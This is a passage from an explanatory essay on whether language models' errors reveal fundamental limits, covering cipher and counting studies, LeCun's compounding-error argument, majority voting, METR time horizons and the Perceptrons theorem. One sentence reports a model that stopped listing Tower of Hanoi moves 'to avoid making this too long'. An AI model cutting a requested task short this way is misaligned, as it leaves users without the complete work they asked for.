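McCoy and colleagues claimed only that some inputs are harder than others for language models. They explicitly did not claim that the models can't do these tasks. GPT-4 was much better than GPT-3.5 on almost every task, but its errors followed the same pattern. Letting GPT-4 work through the ciphers step by step also raised its scores without removing the pattern.

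### Did a reasoning model break the pattern?

In September 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, which it had trained by reinforcement learning to write a long chain of thought before answering. If the pattern came from next-word prediction, the extra training might have weakened it. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) gave o1 several of the old tasks. The table compares o1's results on rot-13 with GPT-4's.

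| Model | Probable sentences decoded | Improbable sentences decoded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 51% | 13% |
| o1 | 92% | 47% |

o1 did almost as well on improbable sentences as GPT-4 had done on probable ones. But failures fell by 84% on probable sentences and by only 39% on improbable ones, so the error pattern became more pronounced. o1 failed 6.6 times as often on improbable sentences as on probable ones, compared with 1.8 times for GPT-4.

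But the gap between common and rare tasks nearly disappeared. When making acronyms, o1 scored 100% using the first letter of each word, which is common, and 99.9% using the second letter, which is rare. Its scores were also similar on the common and rare versions of the other tasks, including sorting.

That could mean that o1 no longer depended on how common a task was, or that the tasks had become too easy to reveal any difference, which is called a ceiling effect. If a ten-year-old and a mathematician both get full marks on a times-table test, that doesn't show they are equally good at maths. Even a large relative difference is hard to detect near the ceiling. If a model fails on 20% of questions for the rare version of a task and 10% for the common one, about 200 questions of each kind will usually reveal the difference, by the standards used earlier for detecting a floor. If the rates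 are 0.2% and 0.1%, it takes about 23,500 of each.

McCoy and colleagues therefore made the tasks harder. In the sorting test, every word now began with "i", so o1 had to compare at least the second letters. It did substantially better at alphabetical order than at reverse order. The gap between rot-13 and rot-12 also came back when the messages were less probable sentences. So the earlier equal scores were at least partly a ceiling effect.

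o1 also used far more tokens (words and pieces of words) on the rare versions of the cipher and acronym tasks than on the common versions, even though its accuracy was almost the same. Psychologists use reaction times in a similar way, because someone who gets every answer right may still take longer over the difficult ones. In the other three pairs of tasks, however, o1 used about the same number of tokens for both versions.

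Token counts are weaker evidence than errors, because a model with a good method might use more tokens on improbable answers just to check them. If a decoded message comes out as a jumble of words, it is sensible to suspect a mistake and go over the work again.

### Do newer models still prefer the familiar?

By late 2026, some of these gaps have evidently shrunk. Arithmetic in an unusual number base is a rare version of a common task, and Queen and Zou list failures at it among those that have largely disappeared. Ciphers no longer look like an obvious weak point. *Claude Fable 5.1 Solves the Cyphral Distich* (Jaff, 2026) reports that the model took 44 minutes to solve a cipher that had gone unsolved for about 370 years. Neither result shows whether the pattern has gone, because good scores on easy arithmetic may be another ceiling effect and the old cipher has no common version to compare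 it with.

In *EsoLang-Bench*, Sharma and Chopra (2026) made a more direct comparison. They wrote 80 short programming problems and asked models to solve them in ordinary languages such as Python and in deliberately strange ones such as Brainfuck, which has only eight single-character commands. The best models solved every problem in Python, but no model solved more than about 11% in any of the strange languages, even with the language's documentation in the prompt.

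The comparison between programming languages is much less controlled than the one between rot-13 and rot-12. These languages are rare, but their inventors also made them awkward on purpose. The scores also don't follow rarity closely. GitHub, a code-sharing site, has about 2,000 projects labelled Brainfuck and fewer than 100 labelled Befunge-98, yet the best score was higher in Befunge-98.

Three months later, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026), in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, let models run and correct their programs. GPT-5.4 had solved two of the 80 Brainfuck problems in a single attempt without these tools. It now solved 79, mostly by writing Python programs that generated the Brainfuck, which nobody had told it to do. When it had to write the Brainfuck directly, it solved 29.

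So GPT-5.4 was still far better in the familiar language, and it overcame the difficulty by turning an unfamiliar task into a familiar one, as a good human programmer probably would. Anyone who needs a working Brainfuck program can therefore regard the problem as nearly solved, but the 29 is the relevant figure for how well the model handles unfamiliar symbols.

Better instructions can also narrow the gap. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) describes a way to generate instructions for a task. On shift ciphers, these instructions helped most with the less common shifts, which suggests that part of the gap came from models failing to find a suitable method rather than being unable to apply one. Most of the models tested, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, were old by then.

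### How much should a changed number matter?

In the tests so far, the researchers knew which version of a task should be harder. Another approach is to make changes that shouldn't affect the difficulty. Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, used a simple puzzle. If Alice has three brothers and six sisters, how many sisters does Alice's brother have? The answer is seven, because Alice is also his sister. They changed only the numbers of brothers and sisters, keeping both at seven or below.

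GPT-4 was right almost every time with one pair of numbers and almost never with another, over 60 attempts at each. This difference isn't visible in its average of 48% across models' main prompts and all versions of the puzzle. GPT-4 could evidently do the addition, because it and other models did well when asked how many girls there were in total, which requires the same addition and has the same answer.

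The reasoning models of early 2025 scored higher on average, but most models' scores still varied widely between equivalent versions of a puzzle. DeepSeek-R1, for instance, averaged 59% on a version about friends instead of siblings. The scores of OpenAI's o1-preview and o3-mini varied only slightly and were above 70% across three kinds of puzzle, but Nezhurina and colleagues couldn't rule out that these two models had been trained on similar puzzles.

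Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out a month after the original puzzle, solved it reliably but did badly on a close, unpublished variant. The researchers deliberately produced the same result by training a small model on the original puzzle. Its scores on that puzzle rose from almost zero to almost perfect, but it still failed the variant.

These swings are strong evidence that the models lacked a general method for the puzzle. They are weaker evidence about what the models did instead, because nobody had predicted which numbers would cause errors. Nezhurina and colleagues also acknowledge that their puzzles are not very diverse. A language model might handle most simple problems consistently and be unusually bad at this one.

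### Is it still the same failure if the inputs are harder?

When a model stops failing on short lists but still fails on longer ones, critics may say that the failure has only moved. In *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability* (May 2026), Dai and Fan measured the length at which models start to fail. They gave 126 language model versions a row of identical items, such as "a, a, a", and asked how many there were. They started with about 32 items and lengthened the row while the model's average error stayed below 5% of the row's length. The models couldn't use outside tools, such as a counting program.

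Newer models could often count further, but every model eventually broke down. Models typically counted exactly up to a certain length and then jumped to round numbers such as 500 or 1,000, even when these were far from the correct count. If a model had a small, constant chance of missing each item, its answers would at first be off by only one or two.

Dai and Fan then examined the internal activity of Gemma 3, an open model that made its first mistake at 27 items. Up to about that length, a pattern of activity in the network rose steadily with the count, but beyond it the pattern no longer did. When they copied activity from a row of one length into the network as it processed a row of another length, the answer changed. This is much better evidence of a shared mechanism than the wrong answers alone, though it comes from a small number of open models and may not apply to all models.

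Whether longer rows produce "the same failure" depends on what we are asking. If the limit moves from 27 items to 2,000, somebody who counts lists of 100 no longer has a problem. The new limit is still compatible with the claim that the model lacks a rule for counting that works at any length. But it doesn't prove that claim, because a model might have the rule and run out of something like memory, as listeners do with Chomsky's nested sentence. Dai and Fan partly answer this defence with their finding that models that wrote long chains of thought used many more tokens but often counted no further.

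If a critic can keep making inputs harder until a model fails, finding a failure is not a severe test in Mayo's sense. McCoy and colleagues avoided this problem in their harder sorting test. They used words beginning with "i", which made sorting harder in both alphabetical and reverse order, and predicted a difference between the two. If o1 had made equally many mistakes on both, the prediction would have failed. The counting test has no such comparison, so its best evidence is the sudden collapse and the activity inside the network.

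GPT-4 was most accurate at common numbers in 2023, and the models of 2026 fall back on common numbers when they lose count. This similarity is weak evidence of a single cause, because a person who loses count of a large crowd will also guess a round number, such as 500 rather than 487.

### Errors that repeat and errors that vary

Two models with the same failure rate on the same questions can make different kinds of errors. Suppose both get 30% of their answers wrong. A model with systematic errors always fails the same 30% of questions and always gets the rest right. A model with random errors has a 30% chance of failing any question each time it tries.

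Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, split models' errors in this way by asking each question at least 30 times. They used the standard statistical formula

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from each other. The formula is easiest to follow with answers that are simply right or wrong. If a model gets a question right with probability *p*, the bias is 1 − *p* and the variance is *p*(1 − *p*). These give

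(1 − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*) = 1 − *p*

which is the failure rate. For the model that always fails the same questions, all 30 percentage points are bias. For the other model, 9 points are bias and 21 are variance, so 70% of its error is random.

The researchers found that the random share of errors grew when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. They also compared models of different sizes within one family, Qwen3. The larger models made fewer errors on every group of questions. Their remaining errors were more systematic on easy questions and tended to be more random on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy.

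Systematic errors support the persistence argument better than random ones. A model that fails a question 30 times out of 30 probably has wrong information or a method that doesn't work on it, and more attempts won't help. If it gets the question right 20 times out of 30, it can at least produce the answer. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several attempts by o4-mini, the variance fell in proportion to the number of attempts and the bias stayed the same. This is why voting among attempts helps with some failures and not with others.

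The errors on Nezhurina and colleagues' puzzle are clearly systematic. GPT-4 failed one version almost every time, and when models did badly on a version, their answers usually clustered on particular wrong numbers. The cipher results are harder to classify because McCoy and colleagues set GPT-4 to choose the most probable continuation at every step. It would have given nearly the same answer each time with that setting, so its answers can't show whether an error would recur under other settings.

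A persistent error pattern doesn't show that the errors are systematic, because random errors can also produce one. If a model decodes each probable sentence correctly 92% of the time and each improbable one 47% of the time, the difference between the two groups is stable even though no particular sentence always fails.

Systematic errors aren't necessarily permanent either. Better data may be enough to fix a model that consistently gives the wrong capital for a country. Faulty answer keys can also make errors look systematic, which may partly explain the result for larger models on easy questions. Random errors can also be hard to eliminate, especially in long tasks where an early mistake can't be undone.

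### What can a stable pattern prove?

The cipher example shows how a cause can remain while its effects shrink. GPT-4's reading of the letters favoured "chanted" by an imagined 20 to 1, too little to overcome its 100 to 1 preference for "changed". Suppose a later model has the same preference but reads the letters more reliably, so that its reading favours "chanted" by 10,000 to 1. Overall, it will then favour the right word by 100 to 1. Its remaining errors will still fall on improbable words, but only on those extremely improbable compared with a close alternative. If it read the letters even more reliably, there could be hardly any errors left.

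A stable pattern is evidence about the mechanism behind the errors, but not about how rare they can become. For example, failure rates of 10% on common tasks and 40% on rare ones could fall to 1% and 4%, and then to 0.1% and 0.4%. The failure rate on rare tasks would stay four times as high even if both rates kept falling toward zero.

People show similar patterns. Most of us can recite the alphabet much faster forwards than backwards, and nobody concludes that we don't know the order of the letters. McCoy and colleagues note that people also read probable sentences more easily and do better on tasks they have practised. They suspect that people depend on familiarity less than language models do, because a person can apply an explicit rule step by step, but they didn't test people on the same tasks. The gap between common and rare tasks shrank in o1, which also works step by step, and this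 fits their suspicion.

The pattern also isn't enough to identify the cause very precisely. McCoy and colleagues expect almost any system that learns statistically to do better on common tasks, whether or not it learns by predicting the next word. o1's bias toward probable text might arise when it writes the answer, as in older models, or when it chooses between possible chains of thought, so the same pattern in two models may have partly different causes.

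Two kinds of result would count against a common cause. One is a change in the pattern of errors, for instance if a new model's cipher errors depended on the length of the message and no longer on how probable it was. The other is a gap that closes on harder items. To avoid a ceiling effect, researchers could make the messages hard enough that a model fails on about half of them, then compare rot-13 with rot-12. Equal scores would be good evidence that the model no longer depends on how common the shift is. The small swings of o1-preview and o3-mini on the family and friends puzzles are also some evidence against a common cause, if those models hadn't already seen similar puzzles.

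We need the failure rates themselves to forecast whether the errors will disappear. On improbable rot-13 sentences, the rate fell from 87% with GPT-4 to 53% with o1, but two figures are too few to estimate the level at which it might stop falling.

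## Can a lower error rate amount to a difference in kind?

Even a very low error rate can ruin a task that has enough steps. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, used this to argue that language models have a fundamental limit. Suppose each token has a probability *e* of taking an answer outside the set of correct answers. If these errors are independent and nothing repairs them, an answer of *n* tokens is correct with probability

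(1 − *e*)^*n*

An answer has an even chance of being correct at about 69 tokens when *e* is 1%, and at about 693 tokens when *e* is 0.1%. In a Harvard lecture, *Objective-Driven AI* (2024), LeCun called language models "doomed" and the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)". In earlier posts, reproduced on the Japanese web page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, he granted that training can make *e* smaller. But he held that this could only reduce the problem, because the chance of a correct answer would still fall exponentially with length.

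LeCun's argument is better than the usual persistence argument because he accepts that errors become rarer and calculates how much that helps. Cutting *e* to a tenth lets a model write answers about ten times as long, but it will still almost certainly fail at some greater length. If he is right, a lower error rate is only a difference in degree.

### Can a model recover from its mistakes?

The algebra is correct, but Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, points out that it assumes a constant error rate, independent errors and no repairs. LeCun called independence "a very strong assumption" on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*). According to PPC Land, he had added the independence assumption to his slide by September 2025, but his conclusion was the same.

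Repairs make the biggest difference. Models often correct their own mistakes in a chain of thought, as in "7 × 8 = 54, no, 56". Suppose a model has a 1% chance of going off track at each step and, once off track, a 20% chance of getting back at each step. In the long run it will be on track about 95% of the time, whether it has taken 100 steps or 100,000. Without repairs, its chance of still being on track after 1,000 steps would be 0.004%. Miranda proposes testing whether the calculation with repairs or the one without better describes systems whose steps an outside program checks, such as a proof checker.

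LeCun could reply that *e* should count only the errors a model never corrects. That would rescue the formula, but *e* would no longer be the rate of visible mistakes, and it might fall as the model gets further into an answer.

Errors can also make further errors more likely. A model trained on other people's text has to continue its own, including its mistakes, which may be unlike anything it saw in training. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, describe how one wrong choice at an important point can lead to a long passage that is fluent, consistent and wrong. They argue that few tokens carry this risk, citing research in which only about 9% of tokens depended much on distant context. If an answer of 10,000 tokens had only 100 risky ones, each with an error rate of 0.1%, it would be correct about 90% of the time. If all 10,000 were equally risky, it would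 be correct about 0.005% of the time.

That example assumes the number of risky tokens grows more slowly than the answer's length. If risky tokens always make up 9% of the answer, the decline is still exponential, but about eleven times slower. Arbuzov and colleagues suggest that the number levels off in many tasks, but acknowledge that nobody has measured all the parts of their model together.

### What does voting change?

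Someone can also correct a model's errors from outside by asking the same question three times and taking the majority answer. Suppose there are two possible answers and each attempt is wrong with probability *p*, independently of the others. The majority is wrong if exactly two attempts are wrong, which has probability 3*p*²(1 − *p*), or if all three are, which has probability *p*³. Together these come to

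3*p*² − 2*p*³

With a majority vote among three attempts, an error rate of 1% becomes about 0.03%, but an error rate of 60% becomes 65%. The table shows the error rates when the voting is repeated, so that nine attempts give a majority of three majorities, and so on.

| Attempts | Starting at 1% | Starting at 40% | Starting at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 40% | 60% |
| 3 | 0.03% | 35% | 65% |
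| 9 | 0.00003% | 28% | 72% |
| 27 | practically 0% | 20% | 80% |
| 81 | practically 0% | 10% | 90% |

Suppose a question has two possible answers, and a model's error rate falls from 60% to 40%. Its single answers are only modestly better, but the effect of majority voting reverses. Adding votes made the old model's answer worse, whereas it can make the new model's answer as reliable as the budget allows. In this sense a lower error rate can amount to a difference in kind, even if nothing new has appeared inside the model. The threshold is 50% only when there are two possible answers. When wrong answers are scattered among many possibilities, the right answer only has to be more common than any single wrong one.

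The mathematician John von Neumann studied a harder version of this problem in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1956). He wanted to build reliable machines from parts that sometimes fail, including the parts that count the votes. If a vote-counting part fails with probability ε, and each of its three inputs is wrong with probability η, its output is wrong with probability

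ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³)

If ε is 1%, a signal's error rate settles at about 1.03%, however many of these voting stages it passes through. If ε is more than one sixth, the error rate climbs towards 50%, at which point the signal carries no information.

This keeps errors from accumulating, but the result is still no more reliable than the last part in the chain. Von Neumann therefore sent each signal along a bundle of wires and used the value that most of them carried. In the design he analysed, if each part failed less than about 1% of the time, adding wires could make the chance of misreading a bundle arbitrarily small. Voting is easier with language models in one respect, because an ordinary program can count their votes almost perfectly.

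Voting does not reduce systematic errors, which recur on the same input. If a model has a 1% chance of error on every step, three votes reduce this to 0.03%. If it always gives the same wrong answer on 1% of steps, the rate is still 1% after a thousand votes, and a task of 69 such steps again has only a 50% chance of success. LeCun's formula therefore still applies after voting, but *e* becomes the share of steps on which the most common answer is wrong.

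Arbuzov and colleagues cite an experiment in which majority voting raised a model's score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, by 17.9 percentage points. Voting relies on independent answers, and letting models discuss their answers can undermine that independence. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) uses the mathematics of error-correcting codes to analyse how models check each other, but leaves out general debate because the messages can be persuasive and "sometimes confidently wrong".

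### Why did reasoning models fail at the Tower of Hanoi?

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published some of the best-known evidence that language models break down on long tasks in *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025). They gave reasoning models puzzles whose length could be varied. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a spare peg and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Solving it with *N* disks takes at least 2^*N* − 1 moves, so five disks need 31 moves and eight need 255.

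Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the Tower of Hanoi puzzle almost every time with five disks and almost never with eight or more. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that reasoning models can solve harder puzzles than models that answer without a chain of thought, but eventually meet "the same fundamental limitations".

The suddenness of the collapse is weak evidence for that conclusion. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, so at a constant error rate it roughly squares the chance of success. A model that got 1% of moves wrong would solve five disks 73% of the time, six 53%, seven 28%, eight 8% and nine 0.6%. A graph of success rate against number of disks would look like a collapse, even though the model's error rate per move stays the same.

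A constant error rate doesn't explain everything. As the puzzles approached the size at which the models failed, the models began to write less reasoning, even though they were well below their length limit. Claude could also make about 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but went wrong after about four in River Crossing, a puzzle about ferrying people under certain restrictions. Shojaee and colleagues suspected that long River Crossing solutions are rare online, which would fit the pattern of models doing worse on rare tasks.

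The researchers also gave the models an algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi, and the models still failed at about the same puzzle size. The researchers found this surprising because following a method should be easier than discovering one. But we would expect this result if the models already knew the method and were making slips while carrying it out.

Alex Lawsen responded the same month with *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), written mostly by the language model Claude Opus. Lawsen's strongest objection was that River Crossing has no solution with six or more pairs of people and a boat that holds three. Shojaee and colleagues had marked models as failing puzzles that nobody could solve. This was a mistake, but it doesn't affect the Tower of Hanoi results.

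Lawsen blamed those failures on the length of the answers. In someone else's replication, a model had stopped listing moves "to avoid making this too long". Stopping early like this may explain some failures, but the output limit can't directly explain most of them. Lawsen estimated that the 64,000-token limit left room for 12 or 13 disks, and most models failed before nine.

Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks. They nearly always succeeded, though Lawsen ran only a few trials. The models could therefore state a general method, or at least reproduce a famous program, which is good evidence that they knew how to solve the puzzle. But the result doesn't show that they could carry out thousands of moves themselves, which is what Shojaee and colleagues had tested.

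### How did a small model make a million correct moves?

Five months later, a team at Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without an error. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that doesn't write a long chain of thought before answering. Their system, MAKER, worked as follows:

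1. It asked the model for one move at a time. Each request contained the rules, a strategy, the current position and the previous move, but none of the earlier history.
2. It threw away any response that was badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens.
3. It repeated the request until one answer was three votes ahead of every other, then passed the new position to the next request.

Splitting up the task helped even before any voting. The error rate per move was roughly one in 1,000 and stayed about the same as the number of disks grew. At that rate, a model with one vote per move would solve eight disks about 77% of the time and ten disks about 36% of the time, but it would have practically no chance of solving 20.

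Voting made up the difference. If a single vote is wrong with probability *p*, and all the wrong votes go to the same answer, that answer gets *k* votes ahead first with probability

*p*^*k* ÷ (*p*^*k* + (1 − *p*)^*k*)

With *p* at 0.1% and a required lead of three, the chance that voting picks a wrong move is about one in a billion, so the chance of any error in a million moves is about 0.1%. Raising the required lead to four would make each move about 1,000 times more reliable, enough to complete a billion moves with the same 0.1% risk. In LeCun's formula, a task 1,000 times longer needs a model that makes 1,000 times fewer errors, but with voting the same model can do it for a little more money per move.

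The errors were only approximately independent. If they had been fully independent, the first two votes should both have been wrong on at most one or two of the million moves. When the researchers counted long and badly formatted responses as votes, both were wrong much more often. Responses of more than about 700 tokens were wrong around 10% of the time, apparently because the model's reasoning had become muddled and it kept generating text. Throwing them away removed many of the shared errors, but one move still took 18 rounds of voting, for no obvious reason. If the model had consistently given the wrong answer more often than the right one on even a single move, the whole attempt would have failed.

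MAKER refutes the claim that an unreliable language model can't complete very long tasks. LeCun had said that a solution would require models that don't produce one token after another, but MAKER uses GPT-4.1 mini, which does. He could fairly answer that MAKER is itself a major redesign, since a conventional program keeps track of the position and selects the winning answer. MAKER also isn't an example of scaling in the usual sense, because the model was no larger or better trained.

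The puzzle suited the method unusually well because people had supplied the strategy, every step was small and similar, and each step had one right answer that a program could compare exactly. Meyerson and colleagues say it is an open question which important problems can be divided this way. They report promising early results on multiplying long numbers, where the models also had to decide how to split the task.

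### Do AI agents have a half-life?

Most long tasks don't come with a list of steps, so researchers often measure length by how long a task takes a person. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, gave AI agents (models that can take actions such as running programs) 170 tasks, mainly in software and related research. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. In early 2025 the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of 59 minutes, and the longest horizon had been doubling about every seven months.

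In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord found that a simple formula fitted METR's results fairly well. It assumes that each agent has a constant hazard rate, meaning that it is equally likely to fail in every minute of the time a human would need for the task. This is LeCun's formula with minutes instead of tokens. Under this assumption, the 50% horizon is a half-life, like that of a radioactive atom. An agent with a half-life of one hour completes 50% of one-hour tasks, 25% of two-hour tasks and 12.5% of three-hour tasks.

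The formula predicts how much shorter an agent's horizon becomes when users need more reliability. The 80% horizon should be about 1/3 of the 50% horizon, the 99% horizon about 1/70, and the 99.9% horizon about 1/700. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon was 15 minutes, about 1/4 of its 50% horizon, which is within the margin of error of the predicted third.

Ord noticed that people did better on long tasks than a constant hazard rate would predict. In METR's data, they completed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half and more than 20% of those that took twelve hours. With a constant hazard rate, they would have completed about 0.4% of the twelve-hour tasks. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting earlier mistakes, but warned that mixing people of different ability could produce the same pattern.

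In January 2026, Gus Hamilton reanalysed METR's data in a blog post, using a formula that allows the hazard rate to change during a task:

chance of success = exp(−(λ*t*)^κ)

Here *t* is the length of the task, and λ sets how quickly the agent tends to fail. The shape, κ, sets how the hazard rate changes during the task. If κ is 1, the rate is constant, and if κ is below 1, the agent becomes less likely to fail as it goes on. Hamilton's estimate of κ was below 1 for every model, typically about 0.6, compared with about 0.37 for people. Newer models had a lower λ, but κ hardly changed.

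Ord accepted the correction in February in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. The table shows why the shape matters by comparing three agents that each have a 50% horizon of one hour.

| Shape (κ) | Success on 6-minute tasks | On 1-hour tasks | On 10-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (constant hazard rate) | 93% | 50% | 0.1% |
| 0.6 (typical AI agent) | 84% | 50% | 6% |
| 0.37 (people) | 74% | 50% | 20% |

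Ord points out that a lower κ isn't simply better. For the same 50% horizon, it means a higher success rate on very long tasks but a lower one on short tasks.

### Is an unchanged shape a sign of a fundamental limit?

One could interpret κ as measuring how well agents recover from mistakes. On that reading, scaling has made agents fail less often but not recover better, and people still differ from them in kind. This would be a sophisticated version of the persistence argument, because it concerns a specific feature that has not changed as agents improved.

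But κ can be below 1 even if nobody ever recovers from a mistake. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of failing each hour on half of all tasks, and a 5% chance on the other half. In the first hour, 27.5% of attempts fail. By the sixth hour, nearly all the remaining attempts are on the easier tasks, so only about 7% of them fail. The overall hazard rate falls by three quarters, although it never changes within any task. METR's tasks vary in difficulty, and its human results also mix different people, so the gap between 0.6 and 0.37 is only weak evidence that people and agents work differently.

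The estimates for individual models are also noisy. Claude Opus 4.5 had a very good 50% horizon but only an average 80% horizon, so Ord expected its κ to be closer to the human value. Instead, its κ was typical of AI agents and its λ was close to the human value, which Ord found puzzling.

A constant κ doesn't limit how long a task agents can complete. When κ is fixed, halving λ doubles the horizon at every level of reliability. An agent with a κ of 0.6 and a low enough λ would complete month-long tasks more reliably than any person. The horizon would stop growing only if λ stopped falling, and we can't infer from a constant κ whether it will.

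### How long are the tasks that agents can now complete?

So far λ seems to be falling faster. In November 2026, METR reported that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows about tenfold each year. If Ord's original formula were right, an increase from one hour to 27 would mean the chance of failing in any given minute had dropped by about 96%. LeCun's exponential decline may still describe each model fairly well, but the length at which it becomes a problem has been growing exponentially.

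The growth rate is better established than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the results to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a consistent error in the human times could put the horizons off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A horizon of 27 hours could then be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. The choice of tasks also affects the estimates. When METR (2026) updated its tasks in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89.

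A 50% horizon is also weak evidence of whether an agent is reliable enough to work unsupervised. An agent with a 50% horizon of 27 hours should succeed 99% of the time on tasks of up to about 23 minutes if its hazard rate is constant, but only on tasks of up to about 84 seconds if its κ is 0.6. The S-shaped curve that METR fits to the data gives 99% horizons about 20 times as long as Hamilton's formula does, and Ord reports that METR's curve fits slightly better. Ord therefore regards the 99% horizons as deeply uncertain.

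*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could spoil the result. By the rule of three, an agent would have to complete about 300 tasks of a given length without a failure to show that it succeeds at least 99% of the time. Because the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, METR expects 99% horizons to do the same. That is reasonable, but it is an extrapolation to the reliability that many jobs require.

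Progress is also harder to establish on tasks without checkable answers. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam compared extrapolations of METR's results with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those in Google's.

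These comparisons suggest that lower error rates will be hardest to turn into reliable performance on long tasks where voting can't reliably pick out the better answer. MAKER could compare two proposed moves exactly and discard the one with fewer votes. Two research plans will rarely match word for word, and the more popular one may still be bad. Because the comparisons involve different kinds of work, they don't show that METR measured its own tasks wrongly.

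## What does a mathematical proof of a limit settle?

LeCun's formula was correct, but its conclusion did not hold for real systems because they broke its assumptions. Critics of neural networks sometimes make a stronger argument by citing a theorem that no system of a certain kind can do a certain task. The best-known of these theorems concern early neural networks, the design behind current language models, and the facts that language models invent. The mathematics is sound, but people often cite the theorems as proof of more than they show.

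### What did *Perceptrons* prove?

Frank Rosenblatt developed the perceptron, an early kind of neural network, in the 1950s. In *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT wrote that perhaps a hundred groups had experimented with such machines. Minsky and Papert wanted to know why the machines usually worked well on very simple problems but rapidly got worse on harder ones, and why making them larger seldom helped much.

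The simplest perceptron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, and outputs 1 if the total is above a threshold and 0 if not. It can't compute exclusive-or, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Call the weights *a* and *b* and the threshold *t*. The perceptron would have to satisfy four conditions:

- Inputs 0 and 0 give 0, so 0 ≤ *t*.
- Inputs 1 and 0 give 1, so *a* > *t*.
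- Inputs 0 and 1 give 1, so *b* > *t*.
- Inputs 1 and 1 give 0, so *a* + *b* ≤ *t*.

Since *a* and *b* are both greater than *t*, their sum is greater than 2*t*, which is at least *t* because *t* isn't negative. So *a* + *b* > *t*, which contradicts the last condition. No weights meet all the conditions, so training can't find them.

Minsky and Papert's main results were about larger perceptrons, which take a grid of black and white points as input. Each part of a perceptron receives some of the points, and the perceptron adds up the parts' weighted outputs. One task is parity, deciding whether the number of black points is odd. With two points, this is exclusive-or. Their *Linearly Unrecognizable Patterns* (1967) had already proved that a perceptron can compute parity only if at least one part receives every point on the grid.

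The proof uses the fact that parity depends on how many points are black, not on which ones. If a set of weights works, its average over every rearrangement of the points also works. After averaging, the total vote depends only on *m*, the number of black points. If no part depends on more than *k* points, the total is a polynomial in *m* of degree at most *k*, which can cross the threshold at most *k* times. On a grid of *n* points, the answer switches between even and odd *n* times as *m* goes from 0 to *n*, so *k* must be at least *n*.

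The theorem does not determine how often a more limited perceptron fails. On a grid of 20 points, most random patterns have close to ten black points, so a perceptron can use its *k* crossings to classify the most common counts correctly and get only unusual ones wrong. The table gives this method's failure rates on random patterns.

| Most points any part looks at | Patterns it gets wrong |
|---|---|
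| 0 | 50% |
| 4 | 18% |
| 8 | 3.2% |
| 12 | 0.2% |
| 16 | 0.004% |
| 20 | 0% |

The failure rate can get very low, so the theorem doesn't mean that every perceptron except the last is useless at parity. The rates alone don't show that the failure is on its way out, though, because lowering them can take a huge number of parts and enormous weights. If each part only checks whether certain points are all black, the perceptron with a 3.2% failure rate can need about 264,000 parts. Minsky and Papert showed that for perfect parity on 20 points, at least one weight has to exceed a million if the totals for odd and even patterns are to differ by two or more.

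### What difference do hidden layers make?

A hidden layer is a set of units between the inputs and the output. One hidden unit is enough to compute exclusive-or, as Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams explained in *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation* (1985). The hidden unit switches on only when both inputs are 1. The output unit adds the two inputs, subtracts twice the hidden unit's value, and switches on if the result is above 0.5. The result is 1 with one input on and 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 with both on. The impossibility proof doesn't apply, because the output unit now has a third input.

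For parity, their networks learned to count the inputs that were on. One hidden unit switched on if at least one input was on, another if at least two were, and so on. The output unit added and subtracted these units alternately, which gave 1 for odd counts and 0 for even ones. This is consistent with the parity theorem, because every hidden unit was connected to every input. Extra layers wouldn't have helped if each unit had been connected to only a few inputs. With two connections per unit, the output of three layers can depend on at most eight of the network's inputs.

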